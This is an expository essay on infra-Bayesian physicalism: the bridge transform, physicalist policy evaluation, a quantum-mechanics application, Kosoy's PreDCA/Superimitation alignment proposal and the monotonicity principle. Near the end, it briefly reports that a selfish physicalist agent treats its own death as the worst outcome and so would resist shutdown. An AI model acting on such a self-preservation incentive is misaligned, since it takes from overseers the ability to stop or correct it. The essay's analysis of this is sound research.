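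The designer still has to choose which computations the agent values. To define "diamond", the designer needs a theory of physics in which diamonds exist, and then has the agent value the programs that simulate it. The agent's values therefore depend on the theory used to define them, though no longer on which theory of physics turns out to be true. A definition based on hardness and transparency and one based on carbon atoms may pick out the same things in our universe but different things in another. Kosoy and Appel accept that no choice is uniquely right. They also leave open how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

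The premise also requires that there be a fact about which computations a physical object runs. With a sufficiently contrived encoding, one can interpret the vibrations of atoms in a rock as the steps of any program. If that were enough to run a program, every rock would contain every possible pain and pleasure, and no action could change them.

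## The bridge transform: which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel avoid this conclusion with a counterfactual test, which the bridge transform expresses mathematically. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. A calculator that works out 7 × 9 passes the test, because it would show 64 if 7 × 9 were 64. The atoms in the rock would vibrate the same way whatever the program's output, so we have no reason to think the rock runs it.

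### Manifest facts

Manifest facts are facts about program outputs that the physical world determines. Kosoy and Appel represent them by a set α, which contains every computational universe compatible with the physical world. For example, if a working calculator shows 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, α contains only universes in which 7 × 9 = 63.

A program runs if its output is the same in every universe in α. If its output differs between two of them, nothing in the physical world depends on which output is right. In an example with two programs, A and B, that each output 0 or 1, "10" means the universe in which A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

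| α | What the physical world fixes | Programs that run |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | nothing | none |
| {10, 11} | A outputs 1 | A |
| {10} | A outputs 1 and B outputs 0 | A and B |
| {00, 11} | A and B have the same output | none |

The last row could describe a world in which someone has proved that the two programs always agree but has run neither. A program with many possible outputs can also partly run, if the physical world rules out some of those outputs but leaves several.

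This broad sense of "run" only requires the physical world to determine the program's output, not to carry out its steps. A reliable note with the answer on it therefore counts as running the program, just as the calculator does. If the steps matter, for instance because the program simulates a person, the designer has to include programs whose outputs record those steps.

The agent locates itself in the world by applying the test to its own code. On AXRP, Kosoy imagined an agent that might see a red room and would then lift its left or right hand. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the state of the physical world depends on which hand the agent's program chooses on the input "red room".

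A world can run the program on both "red room" and "green room", and it then contains two copies of the agent with different experiences. But α doesn't record how many times a world runs a program on the same input, so a physicalist agent doesn't favour a theory for predicting ten identical copies of it instead of one. Kosoy thinks the number of runs is not well defined anyway. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but the count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays.

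### The two conditions

A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. Its bridge transform, Br(Θ), is a belief about triples (y, α, x). The transform contains every contribution θ over these triples that meets two conditions.

1. θ gives positive probability only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Let s be any function that assigns a computational universe to each computational universe. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they are. Delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and ignore α in the rest. The result must belong to Θ.

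The first condition means the physical world can never rule out the true computational universe. If a program outputs 1, it can't be a manifest fact that the program outputs 0.

The second condition ensures that α contains multiple computational universes only when the physical state doesn't distinguish between them. We should then be able to replace one universe in α with another, keep the physical state fixed, and get a belief that the hypothesis already allows. If the hypothesis rules out that belief, the physical state did contain information about which universe is the true one, and α was too large.

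Ignoring α in the transformed hypothesis gives back exactly the original one, so the transform adds a belief about which programs run without changing the agent's beliefs about mathematics or physics.

### One program and an unreliable screen

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that is dark or lit. If the output is 0, the screen is dark with probability 0.8 and lit with probability 0.2. If the output is 1, dark and lit each have probability 0.5. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

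The possible values of α are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, and the program does not run if α = {0, 1}. To find the highest probability that it does not run, suppose the output is 0. Let *d* be the probability that the program does not run and the screen is dark, and *l* the probability that it does not run and the screen is lit. Condition 2 must hold when *s* changes nothing, so *d* can be at most 0.8 and *l* at most 0.2. It must also hold when *s* changes the output to 1. Since 1 belongs to {0, 1}, the deletion does not remove *d* or *l*, so both must be consistent with a screen whose program outputs 1. This limits each to at most 0.5. The highest probability that the program does not run is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

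| Output | α | Screen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | dark | 0.5 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | lit | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0} | dark | 0.3 |

The remaining 0.3 goes to a dark screen with α = {0}. When *s* changes the output to 1, condition 2 deletes this row, so the row does not have to fit a screen whose program outputs 1.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, here ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that in every one-program case of this kind, the upper probability that the program does not run is 1 minus this distance, which again gives 0.7 here.

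One can picture this as a machine that uses the program only 30% of the time. With probability 0.7, it ignores the program and makes the screen dark five times out of seven. With probability 0.3, it displays the program's output, dark for 0 and lit for 1. The screen is then dark with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the output is 0, and 0.5 if it is 1, as required. No machine that uses the program less often can produce these probabilities.

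The same formula covers the three screens from the earlier discussion of physicalist hypotheses. If the screen shows the program's output without errors, the distance is 1 and the program certainly runs. With 10% errors, the distance is 0.8, so the probability that the program fails to run is at most 0.2. If the screen has no connection to the program, the distance is 0, so that probability can be as high as 1.

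### The properties that justify the definition

One could formalise the counterfactual test in other ways. Kosoy and Appel justify these two conditions mainly by their mathematical properties.

Idempotence means that if we discard the physical states, treat the manifest facts as the physical states, and apply the transform again, we get the same manifest facts. We should want this if α already holds everything that the physical state implies about programs.

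Refinement means that a more informative hypothesis leads to a more informative belief about what runs, whether the agent narrows its credal set or describes the world in more detail. Suppose a computer has a broken screen that is always dark, but its memory chip stores the program's output. A hypothesis that describes only the screen leaves open whether the program runs, but if it also describes the chip, the program certainly runs. The set of programs that run stays the same if the new details depend on the program only through what the agent had already described, as with a camera's blurred copy of the screen.

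The transform can never rule out that a program runs, because a closer look can always reveal another computation. In the example with the unreliable screen, the probability that the program runs can be anything from 0.3 to 1. This property is formally called downward closure. If a contribution belongs to the transform, so does any contribution obtained by shrinking its sets α, as long as they still contain the true universe. Downward closure severely restricts what a physicalist agent can value, and a later "conservative" version of the transform lacks it.

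If the agent learns a mathematical fact about program outputs, it can also update its hypothesis before or after applying the bridge transform and get the same result. If one program's output follows from the outputs of others, the agent can leave it out and derive it at the end, so the result doesn't depend on how many redundant programs the designer included.

For finite sets, small changes in a hypothesis cause only small changes in its transform. This fails when the physical states form a continuum. Suppose a pointer stays at zero if a program outputs 0 and moves by a distance *d* if it outputs 1. For any positive *d*, however small, the two outcomes are distinct and the program certainly runs, but at *d* = 0 it need not run. The test therefore ignores how large a physical difference is. Kosoy and Appel expect that a weaker form of continuity still holds.

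### Mixing can hide a computation

If a bit in the physical world always copies a program's output, the program certainly runs. It also certainly runs if the bit always inverts the output, because the bit still depends on it. But mixing these two hypotheses with equal weights before applying the transform makes the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the program outputs. The distance between the bit's distributions under the two possible outputs is then zero, so the program need not run.

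| Hypothesis | Chance that the bit is 1 if output is 0 | Chance that the bit is 1 if output is 1 | Upper probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit copies the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bit inverts the output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the two | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The bridge transform does not commute with mixing. Mixing can destroy information about programs but can't create it, so mixing after the transform is always at least as informative as mixing before it.

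An agent with a prior over many hypotheses therefore has to choose whether to average them before or after applying the transform. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, discard the physical states, and then average the results using the prior. They needed to do something like this anyway, because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states. They also show that the order makes no difference if every physical state records which hypothesis it belongs to.

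### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

The transform needs Knightian uncertainty about program outputs. In the earlier example, where the screen has no connection to the program, suppose the agent is a Bayesian who gives each output a probability of 1/2. Let *u* be the probability that a contribution in the transform gives to "the program does not run", and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities it gives to the program running and outputting 0 or 1.

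If *s* changes every output to 0, condition 2 deletes only the cases in which the program runs and outputs 1. What remains has a total of *u* + *r*₀, and the agent's belief gives output 0 only 1/2, so

u + r₀ ≤ ½.

Changing every output to 1 gives, in the same way,

u + r₁ ≤ ½.

Adding the two lines gives 2*u* + *r*₀ + *r*₁ ≤ 1. If the contribution is a complete probability distribution, *u* + *r*₀ + *r*₁ is 1, so *u* must be 0. Every complete distribution in the transform therefore gives probability 1 to the program running, even though the screen has nothing to do with the program. A contribution can give probability *u* to "does not run" only if its total probability falls short of 1 by at least *u*.

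With complete Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains one distribution in which the output is certainly 0 and another in which it is certainly 1. Both limits rise from 1/2 to 1, and *u* can be 1.

The same problem arises when the agent is certain of an output. If it knows that 2 + 2 = 4, every belief it allows gives that answer, so the answer is always a manifest fact and the universe trivially counts as running 2 + 2. To ask whether the physical world depends on a program's output, the agent must be able to consider a different output without its own probabilities interfering. For much the same reason, it needs Knightian uncertainty about its own program to choose between actions.

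### An application to quantum mechanics

In the examples so far, a physical state gives every quantity a definite value. Quantum mechanics uses a formula called the Born rule to give probabilities for the results of each possible measurement. But for many pairs of measurements, such as the position and momentum of a particle, it gives no joint probabilities. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses Knightian uncertainty in place of the missing joint probabilities. In that paper, a physical state is a list of results for all possible measurements on the agent and its environment together. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurement, but the correlations between measurements can be anything.

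The agent in this model consists of only a policy and a memory tape that records what it has observed and done. Each computational universe is one policy, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which policy it follows. The bridge transform then gives a belief about which histories the agent, or some copy of it, observes.

Physicists disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum state "collapses" to fit a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation it never collapses, and every result occurs in some branch of the universe. The bridge transform gives an answer between the two. If an event has probability *p* under the Copenhagen interpretation, let *U* be the upper probability that no copy of the agent observes it. Then

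1 − √(1 − (1 − p)²) ≤ U ≤ 1 − p.

(Because of downward closure, the upper probability that some copy *does* observe the event is always 1, so only the opposite question is informative.)

*U* lies between 0.86 and 0.99 for an event with a Copenhagen probability of 1%, and is at most 0.01 for an event with a probability of 99%. The two accounts agree in the statistical sense that, in a long series of experiments, results that strongly violate the Born rule are extremely improbable under the Copenhagen interpretation and so have a *U* close to 1.

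The Copenhagen interpretation and the physicalist model give different probabilities for single observations. Suppose the agent measures a qubit, a quantum system that gives either 0 or 1 when measured, and both results are equally likely. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that nobody sees 0 is 1/2. In the physicalist model, the upper probability that nobody sees 0 is 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

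The reason is again the total variation distance. To test whether a copy of the agent sees 0, we compare its policy with one that acts differently when it sees 0. Someone who only read the memory tape would find a difference half the time. But one joint measurement of the agent and the qubit has a result with probability 2/3 under the original policy and 0 under the altered one. The distance is therefore at least 2/3, and *U* is at most 1/3. Considering all possible measurements lowers this bound to 0.13.

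By symmetry, the same figure applies to the result 1. The upper probability that at least one result goes unseen is at most 0.27, so with a probability of at least 0.73 there are two copies of the agent, one for each result. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore describes the model as a form of many-worlds in which sets of branches have well-defined probabilities. Oddly, branches can in a loose sense disappear, because the upper probability that no copy observes the start of a history can be lower than the upper probability that no copy observes any continuation of it.

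In this model, the agent counts the losses of its best-off copy. If it can always get from any situation to any other, its lowest achievable average loss per step approaches the value under the Copenhagen interpretation. If the first observation has permanent effects, the two averages can remain different. For example, if the qubit determines whether the agent loses nothing or one point at every step forever, the expected loss per step is half a point under the Copenhagen interpretation but only about 0.13 for the physicalist agent, because a copy that loses nothing probably exists. Even in such cases, the same policies are best in the long run under both approaches.

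The two accounts can recommend different actions in "Wigner's friend", a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend measures a particle inside a laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including her. If there is no collapse and the friend acts the same way whatever she sees, Wigner is certain to get a particular result. But if she believes that her measurement caused a collapse, she gives that result a probability of only 1/2, and she may choose the wrong policy if she cares about Wigner's result. The physicalist agent chooses the policy that is best without collapse.

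A commenter on the article objected that this doesn't refute the Copenhagen interpretation as a tool for prediction, since Wigner and his friend never disagree about a result that either has measured. That seems right. The physicalist model is better for an agent that cares about things it won't observe, because it gives that agent a definite rule for choosing.

The application is still far from explaining quantum mechanics. It assumes the Born rule for each measurement rather than deriving it. It also assumes a division between agent and environment, which physicalism was meant to remove, and postulates how the physics depends on the agent's policy. A full treatment would derive this dependence from a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent's code came to exist in that universe, but nobody has formalised such a theory. The results also use the original bridge transform, so they need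 rechecking for the conservative version.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also raises a doubt about the transform itself. Condition 2 allows every function *s* from computational universes to computational universes, including functions that scramble the outputs of unrelated programs all at once. This seems unnatural because a computational universe is a list of separate programs with their outputs. The quantum results mainly need functions that can turn any one universe into any other, so they might still hold under a better definition.

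### Whether there is a fact about what runs

The treatment of known outputs raises a wider objection. Suppose Ann knows that a program outputs 1, Bob does not, and neither has a theory of physics in which anything depends on that output. Under Ann's hypothesis, every possible computational universe gives the output 1, so this is a manifest fact and the program runs. Under Bob's hypothesis, it need not run. Which computations the universe runs then seems to depend on what the observer knows, although physicalism was supposed to give observers no special role.

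Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that Ann is part of the physical world too. Once she learns the output, her brain stores it, so the physical world then determines it. If Bob knows that Ann reasons as a physicalist and will learn the output, he has to agree that it will be a manifest fact, even if he can't say what it is. They conclude only that manifest facts may be objective in some sense, and they would like to prove theorems about when physicalist agents must agree. Such agreement would matter for AI alignment, because an AI with the same loss function as its user could still act against the user's wishes if they disagreed about which computations run.

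The reply works best when Ann's belief is true and Bob knows that she has it. If she is wrongly certain that 91 is prime, then under her hypothesis it is a manifest fact that 91 is prime, which Bob has no reason to accept. It matters less if Ann and Bob describe the world in different amounts of detail. By the refinement property, the one with the more detailed description may find that a program runs where the other had left the question open, but will never contradict the other's finding that a program runs.

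Much also depends on how each agent thinks programs and physics are connected. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent should start with hypotheses about all sorts of connections, including no connection, and let the evidence narrow them down. Under one such hypothesis, a rock's vibrations could depend on the output of any program we like. This hypothesis would need a very contrived encoding, so a simplicity prior should give it little weight, but nobody can say how little until someone defines such a prior.

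Mixing creates a disagreement that their reply does not address. Suppose Ann gives equal weight to two laws of physics, one in which a bit copies a program's output and one in which it inverts it. She applies the transform to each law separately and concludes that the program runs. Bob believes in a single law, under which an unrecorded coin toss decides between copying and inverting, and he concludes that the program need not run. They assign the same probabilities to the bit for each possible output, so they can't tell who is right by looking at the bit once.

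## How a physicalist agent compares policies

A physicalist agent has a belief about which computations the universe runs, and it can consider how that belief would change if its own program behaved differently. Kosoy and Appel calculate the loss of a policy π in five steps.

1. Apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis Θᵢ.
2. Drop the physical states, which leaves a belief about pairs (y, α), where y is the computational universe and α the manifest facts.
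3. Average these beliefs, using the prior weight ζᵢ of each hypothesis. Call the result Λ.
4. Keep only the contributions in Λ that give no probability to pairs inconsistent with π.
5. Take the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain.

If C_π is the set of pairs consistent with π, and L(y, α) is the agent's loss, the result is

L_pol(π) = max { θ(L) : θ ∈ Λ, θ = 0 outside C_π }.

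The agent chooses the policy for which this number is lowest. It can get the same number by finding the worst case under each hypothesis separately and then averaging, because a mixture of contributions puts no weight on the inconsistent pairs only if every contribution in the mixture puts no weight on them. The rule therefore has the same form as the one for weighted mixtures of ordinary infra-Bayesian hypotheses.

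The agent compares policies before it observes anything. Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that it "just decides on some policy in advance". Evidence still matters because the policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. For example, the agent's response to seeing a red room depends mainly on the hypotheses under which its program runs on the input "red room", since the other hypotheses give it little reason to prefer one response to another.

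A reader asked Kosoy why the hypotheses need physical states if the agent drops them in the second step. She replied that the prior should give a simple theory of physics a high weight, and the agent needs the theory's own terms to judge how simple it is. She added that one might state the prior directly in terms of pairs (y, α), which would remove the need for physical states but not for the bridge transform.

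### Which runs count as the agent's own

The fourth step depends on what "consistent with π" means. In the "naive" definition, a pair is consistent if the agent's program outputs the action π prescribes on every possible history. This makes the agent responsible for every run of its program, including runs that someone starts with false memories.

An agent that reasons this way may be unable to learn. Suppose it tests two buttons twice and then presses one. In world A, both tests indicate that button 1 is safe, and pressing button 2 causes a loss of 1. In world B, both tests indicate that button 2 is safe, and pressing it causes no loss. World B also contains a simulator, who starts the agent's program with a false memory of two tests indicating that button 1 is safe, and causes a loss of 1/2 if the program then chooses button 1.

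| Policy | Loss in world A | Loss in world B, naive | Loss in world B, fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tests | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always press button 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

If world A has a weight of 0.2, the naive definition assigns a loss of 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 to following the tests and only 0.2 to always pressing button 2. The agent therefore ignores the tests. More tests wouldn't help, because the simulator could supply false memories of those too.

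Kosoy and Appel's "fair" definition holds the agent responsible only for histories that its program really went through. At every earlier point in such a history, the manifest facts must determine that the program outputs the action the history records. If the agent has a computer, the history must also contain only correct results from it. The false memory doesn't meet this condition because nobody ran the program on the history with just one test in favour of button 1. The agent then treats the simulation's choice as an external event about which it has Knightian uncertainty, and the worst case is a loss of 1/2 whatever its policy. Always pressing button 2 now gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent follows the tests.

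The continuity is logical rather than physical. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can go to sleep and wake up without breaking this continuity, as long as its sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

The fair definition protects the agent against false memories but not false observations. A more thorough simulator could run the program from the start, report a first test in favour of button 1, let the program choose to test again, and then report a second. Every step of this history would be real in the required sense, so the agent would again be responsible for the simulated choice.

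Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have only one result in its favour. They prove that whether a pair is consistent with a policy never depends on what the policy prescribes in histories that the policy itself rules out. A regret bound would be better support. On AXRP, Kosoy said the sort of bound she expects would show that if a harmless experiment can reveal which hypothesis is true, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start.

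### Losses for selfish agents, gliders and diamonds

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences, so its loss depends on the histories on which the universe runs its program. Let *L*(d) be the loss that an ordinary Cartesian agent would assign to a destiny *d*. Kosoy and Appel define the physicalist loss as

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories *h* of max { L(d) : d begins with h }.

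If a history stops early, the agent assumes the worst continuation. When there are several histories, it uses the one with the lowest loss. Suppose a full life lasts three days, and each cold day adds 1/3 to the loss. One copy of the agent has two warm days and is then destroyed. Its worst continuation is a cold third day, so its loss is 1/3. Another copy has one warm day and two cold ones, so its loss is 2/3. The agent's loss is the smaller of the two, 1/3.

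This is a strange selfishness, since a miserable copy doesn't matter if another copy is happy. Kosoy and Appel admit that the formula is somewhat arbitrary. They could have added up the copies' losses in some way instead of taking the minimum, but any formula has to obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never increase the loss.

If an agent cares about things it doesn't observe, the designer supplies a second program. This program calculates the next state of the relevant part of the world from the current state, the agent's action and whatever nature does. A history then counts only if the universe runs both programs on it. The rest of the formula stays the same.

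Kosoy and Appel also consider an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. The relevant programs take a patch of cells as input and calculate the state of the central cell some number of steps later. For four steps, the patch must be 9 × 9 cells, because influence can spread one cell per step.

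A history of the game is admissible if it covers a finite region of space and time, includes every earlier cell that could have affected a later one in the region, and agrees with any outputs that the manifest facts fix. The agent assumes the worst about the rest of the grid and uses the loss of the best admissible history.

Taken literally, this definition does not make the agent build many gliders. The programs ignore where a patch lies, so once the universe has computed how one patch develops, an admissible history can contain that patch any number of times. Outputs that the agent already knows also count as manifest facts, and an agent that knows the game knows how a lone glider moves. A designer who wanted more gliders in the ordinary sense would need a different loss function.

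For a diamond maximiser, the theory of physics that defines "diamond" takes the place of the rule of the game. Knightian uncertainty covers whatever the theory leaves open. A history containing a lot of diamond is real if the universe runs the program that simulates the theory from the corresponding starting conditions. Actual diamonds can satisfy this condition if the agent's hypothesis links the behaviour of physical carbon to the simulation's output.

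### Cartesian problems in physicalist form

If an agent is separate from its environment, the physicalist calculation should agree with the Cartesian one. Suppose an agent pulls lever A or lever B, sees a green or a red light, and then either writes down the colour or doesn't. Green has a loss of 0 and red a loss of 1. Lever A gives green with probability 0.8 and lever B with probability 0.3, so a Cartesian agent expects a loss of 0.2 from A and 0.7 from B.

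Kosoy and Appel translate this problem by restricting the programs to the agent's own program, run on each possible history. Each computational universe is then a policy, and the physical states are destinies. The hypothesis has complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy and, for each policy, assigns destinies the same probabilities as before.

Suppose the destiny is "pulls A, sees green, writes". It is compatible with every policy that pulls A and writes after green, whatever that policy would do after red. The largest possible α contains all these policies. They agree on what the program does at the start and after green, but not after red. The universe therefore runs the program on the history that happened and need not run it on any other. The agent has one complete life, and its physicalist loss equals the Cartesian loss of that destiny. The expected losses are again 0.2 and 0.7.

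Kosoy and Appel prove that the two calculations agree for every causal law. They prove a similar result for an agent with a computer, if what the computer calculates is suitably independent of the agent's program.

The match fails for pseudocausal laws, in which a predictor may simulate the agent in a situation that never arises. For example, a predictor might simulate the agent winning a prize to see whether it would share the money, but give the real agent nothing. A Cartesian agent has no prize in this case, but a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated prize as something it experiences, and the simulated copy's experience may determine its loss.

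Kosoy and Appel suggest two repairs, which they leave for later work. In the first, if the predictor ends the simulation early, the agent assumes the worst continuation for the simulated copy, so that copy is unlikely to be the best-off one. In the second, an agent that isn't selfish could have a loss function that counts only the copies outside simulations. But the designer would then have to say which copies those are, a distinction that physicalism otherwise avoids.

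### No copies, one copy or many

The lever problem has exactly one copy of the agent. A physicalist agent can also have hypotheses under which the universe contains no copy of it, or contains copies that together see everything the agent could see.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Loss if it pulls A | Loss if it pulls B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| One copy, as above | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
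| Copies that see every possible observation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.4 | 0.65 |

A selfish agent's policy makes no difference under two of the hypotheses. If the agent has no copy, its loss is the worst possible, and if it has copies that see everything, its loss is 0 because some copy always sees green. The agent therefore chooses its policy based only on the hypothesis with one copy.

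Physicalist agents can therefore use their own existence as evidence without updating on it. The two earlier theories gave the agent's existence probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1,000. If two policies differ by some amount when the agent exists, they differ by half that amount under the first theory and by a thousandth of it under the second. With equal prior weights, the first theory has 500 times as much influence on the decision.

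The table also shows why a theory can't gain influence just by predicting an enormous universe that contains every possible observer. Kosoy and Appel note that this depends on the loss function. If the agent cared only about its actions, not what it saw, for instance because it hated pulling lever B, its policy would still matter in the universe with copies that see everything. They regard such loss functions as contrived.

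### When copying distorts what agents remember

The physicalist agent ignores how many copies see the same thing. Kosoy has studied a setting where the number of copies does matter, which she calls anthropic reinforcement learning. In this setting, a population of robots all use the same policy, and the environment can copy a robot together with its memories. If the environment makes ten copies of every robot that sees a certain event, a robot picked at random will probably remember the event more often than it physically occurs.

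In Kosoy's first example, a robot in state 0 always moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 turns into two robots, one in each state. The population starts with one robot in state 0. After two steps there are two robots, with the memories 010 and 011, so half of the robots remember a history starting with 010. After three steps there are three robots, with the memories 0101, 0110 and 0111, and the share falls to a third. So no single probability distribution over histories correctly describes a randomly chosen robot at both times.

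In this example the shares eventually settle, and Kosoy showed that a Bayesian hypothesis can describe the long run. That isn't generally possible once the robots can choose actions. Suppose action *c* puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, action *a* doubles every robot in state 0, and action *b* doubles every robot in state 1. Two thirds of the robots will remember that *c* led to state 0 if they all follow *c* with *a*, but only one third will if they all follow it with *b*. The environment is Newcomb-like because the apparent probability that *c* leads to state 0 depends on what the robots do afterwards.

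Kosoy's solution uses the Nirvana construction. Murphy picks a point in time and predicts the robots' policy up to then. The hypothesis simulates the population under this policy and draws one robot's history at random, which the agent then experiences. If the agent acts differently from the prediction, or continues past the chosen time, it gets the maximum reward.

If the robots can learn this hypothesis, the average robot in a late population gets close to the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy thinks this is also the highest average reward possible, but she has not verified it. The same argument works if the random draw gives some robots more weight than others, as long as the method of weighting is fixed. In her view, an agent can therefore be rational by every such method at once and doesn't have to decide how to count minds. But these robots are still Cartesian agents,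 so the construction does not tell a physicalist agent how to count its copies.

### Physicalist intelligence

The calculation so far compares policies for a given program. Kosoy and Appel also use it to score the program itself. Let G* be the policy that program *G* actually follows, and draw a policy π at random from some baseline distribution. The physicalist intelligence of *G* is

g(G) = −log₂ Pr[ L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G*) ].

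If one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well as the program, the program scores 10 bits. If half do, it scores 1 bit. The score depends on the prior and the loss function, so a program can be highly intelligent as a diamond maximiser but score poorly as a glider maximiser.

There is no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI with a perfect score, because the calculation needs the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel expect that, with an unlimited time horizon, programs with arbitrarily high finite scores exist. Such a program would obtain its own source code and search policies by brute force until it found a nearly optimal one.

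### PreDCA and Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy has proposed using this score to make an AI pursue its user's goals. The first version of the proposal is called PreDCA, short for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". Under each hypothesis, the AI uses the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, and looks for agents among them. It then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. After ruling out unsuitable candidates, such as distant aliens that might try to manipulate it, the AI infers the goals of the remaining precursors and pursues those goals.

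To infer a program *G*'s goals, the AI scores each utility function U by g(G|U) − K(U), where g(G|U) is the program's intelligence relative to U and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Subtracting K(U) should exclude empty explanations, such as the theory that a table has the goal of being exactly as it is and achieves it extremely well.

A commenter pointed out that this fails if the baseline gives every sequence of actions the same probability. Suppose a program that takes 1,000 bits to describe makes a million yes-or-no choices. Relative to the goal "do exactly what this program does", its intelligence is a million bits, because only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences matches it. Subtracting the roughly 1,000 bits needed to describe the goal leaves a score of about 999,000, which beats any sensible account of the program's goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior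 as the baseline, which solves this problem. The program's policy then has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its intelligence relative to this goal is at most about 1,000 bits and the score is about zero.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation. The AI should pursue the same goals as the user, but much more effectively. The AI identifies the user by a tight causal loop early in its life, for example because one person in the room reads everything it displays while its camera watches that person. It discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. It infers the user's goals only from the time before it could influence the user, so it has no incentive to change what the user wants.

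The proposal is far from ready to build. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it "currently informal" and expresses hope for an eventual proof that such an AI would be aligned under realistic assumptions. The proposal describes what the AI should optimise but gives no algorithm for doing so. Later notes in the text rename it again, to Computational Superimitation. Kosoy was undecided about whether the AI should model its user as a Cartesian or a physicalist agent. In the original theory, a physicalist user's values would have to obey the monotonicity principle, but human values do not seem to.

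## The monotonicity principle and attempts to remove it

Most people would rather that nobody suffered, even in a simulation. A physicalist agent that uses the original bridge transform can't act on this preference. Suppose a button runs two simulations, one of a person in agony and one of a child eating ice cream. The designer wants the agent to care a lot about the first and a little about the second, so the loss is 0.99 if the agony simulation runs, plus 0.01 if the ice cream simulation doesn't. Pressing the button then has a loss of 0.99, and leaving it alone should have a loss of 0.01.

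But the original transform can never rule out that a program runs. If the agent doesn't press the button, the agony might still be running somewhere that the agent's physics does not describe. The worst case is then agony without ice cream, with a loss of 1, so the agent presses the button.

### Why worst-case evaluation produces the principle

The same thing happens with every loss function. Because the transform is downward closed, the worst case can always replace a set α of manifest facts with a smaller set β that still contains the true universe y, which means that more programs run. For a given loss function L, define

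L̄(y, α) = max { L(y, β) : y ∈ β ⊆ α }.

Kosoy and Appel prove in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that L and L̄ have the same worst-case value under any downward-closed belief. L̄ can't decrease when α grows, because a larger α leaves more sets β to choose from. So whatever loss function the designer chooses, the agent acts as if running more computations never increased its loss. This is the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy described to Filan as the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

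The principle only applies to comparisons between cases in which all programs have the same outputs. An agent can still prefer one output of a program to another, but it can't prefer that the program not run.

Kosoy's own example is a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room. It has no memory, so these are its only two possible experiences. Let R be its program's decision after seeing red and G its decision after seeing green. The universe can run neither, one or both, and the loss must satisfy four inequalities:

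- L(neither) ≥ L(R)
- L(neither) ≥ L(G)
- L(R) ≥ L(both)
- L(G) ≥ L(both)

Seeing nothing is therefore the worst case, and seeing both rooms is the best. Suppose a designer wants the agent to prefer not existing to seeing only green rooms.

| What the agent sees | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither room | 0.5 | 1 |
| red only | 0 | 0.6 |
| green only | 1 | 1 |
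| both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent still prefers red to green. But it doesn't mind seeing a green room in addition to a red one, and it is indifferent between seeing only green and not existing.

### Death, copies and new worlds

For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, because the universe then stops running the agent's program. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. The agent can also never consider an extra copy of itself to make things worse, however miserable the copy is. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, separate world can never do harm on balance.

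Human preferences do not always follow the monotonicity principle. A patient in incurable pain may prefer to die, and many people think a world containing only misery would be worse than no world at all. When a reader asked how the framework could model people who think this way, Kosoy said she didn't know. A year after publication, she called this conflict the strongest objection to the formalism and said every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

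The critic of infra-Bayesianism who came up with the trade of suffering for ice cream argues that the problem does not depend on physicalism. The argument assumes that the badness of *n* identical copies of an experience grows more slowly than *n*. If it grows as √n, the first copy adds 1 to the total, but one more copy after a trillion adds only 0.0000005. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will suppose that quarks contain countless copies of every agony and no copies of the ice cream. One more agony then adds almost nothing to the total, while the ice cream has its full value. A Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden agony than hidden ice cream, so it would not make this trade.

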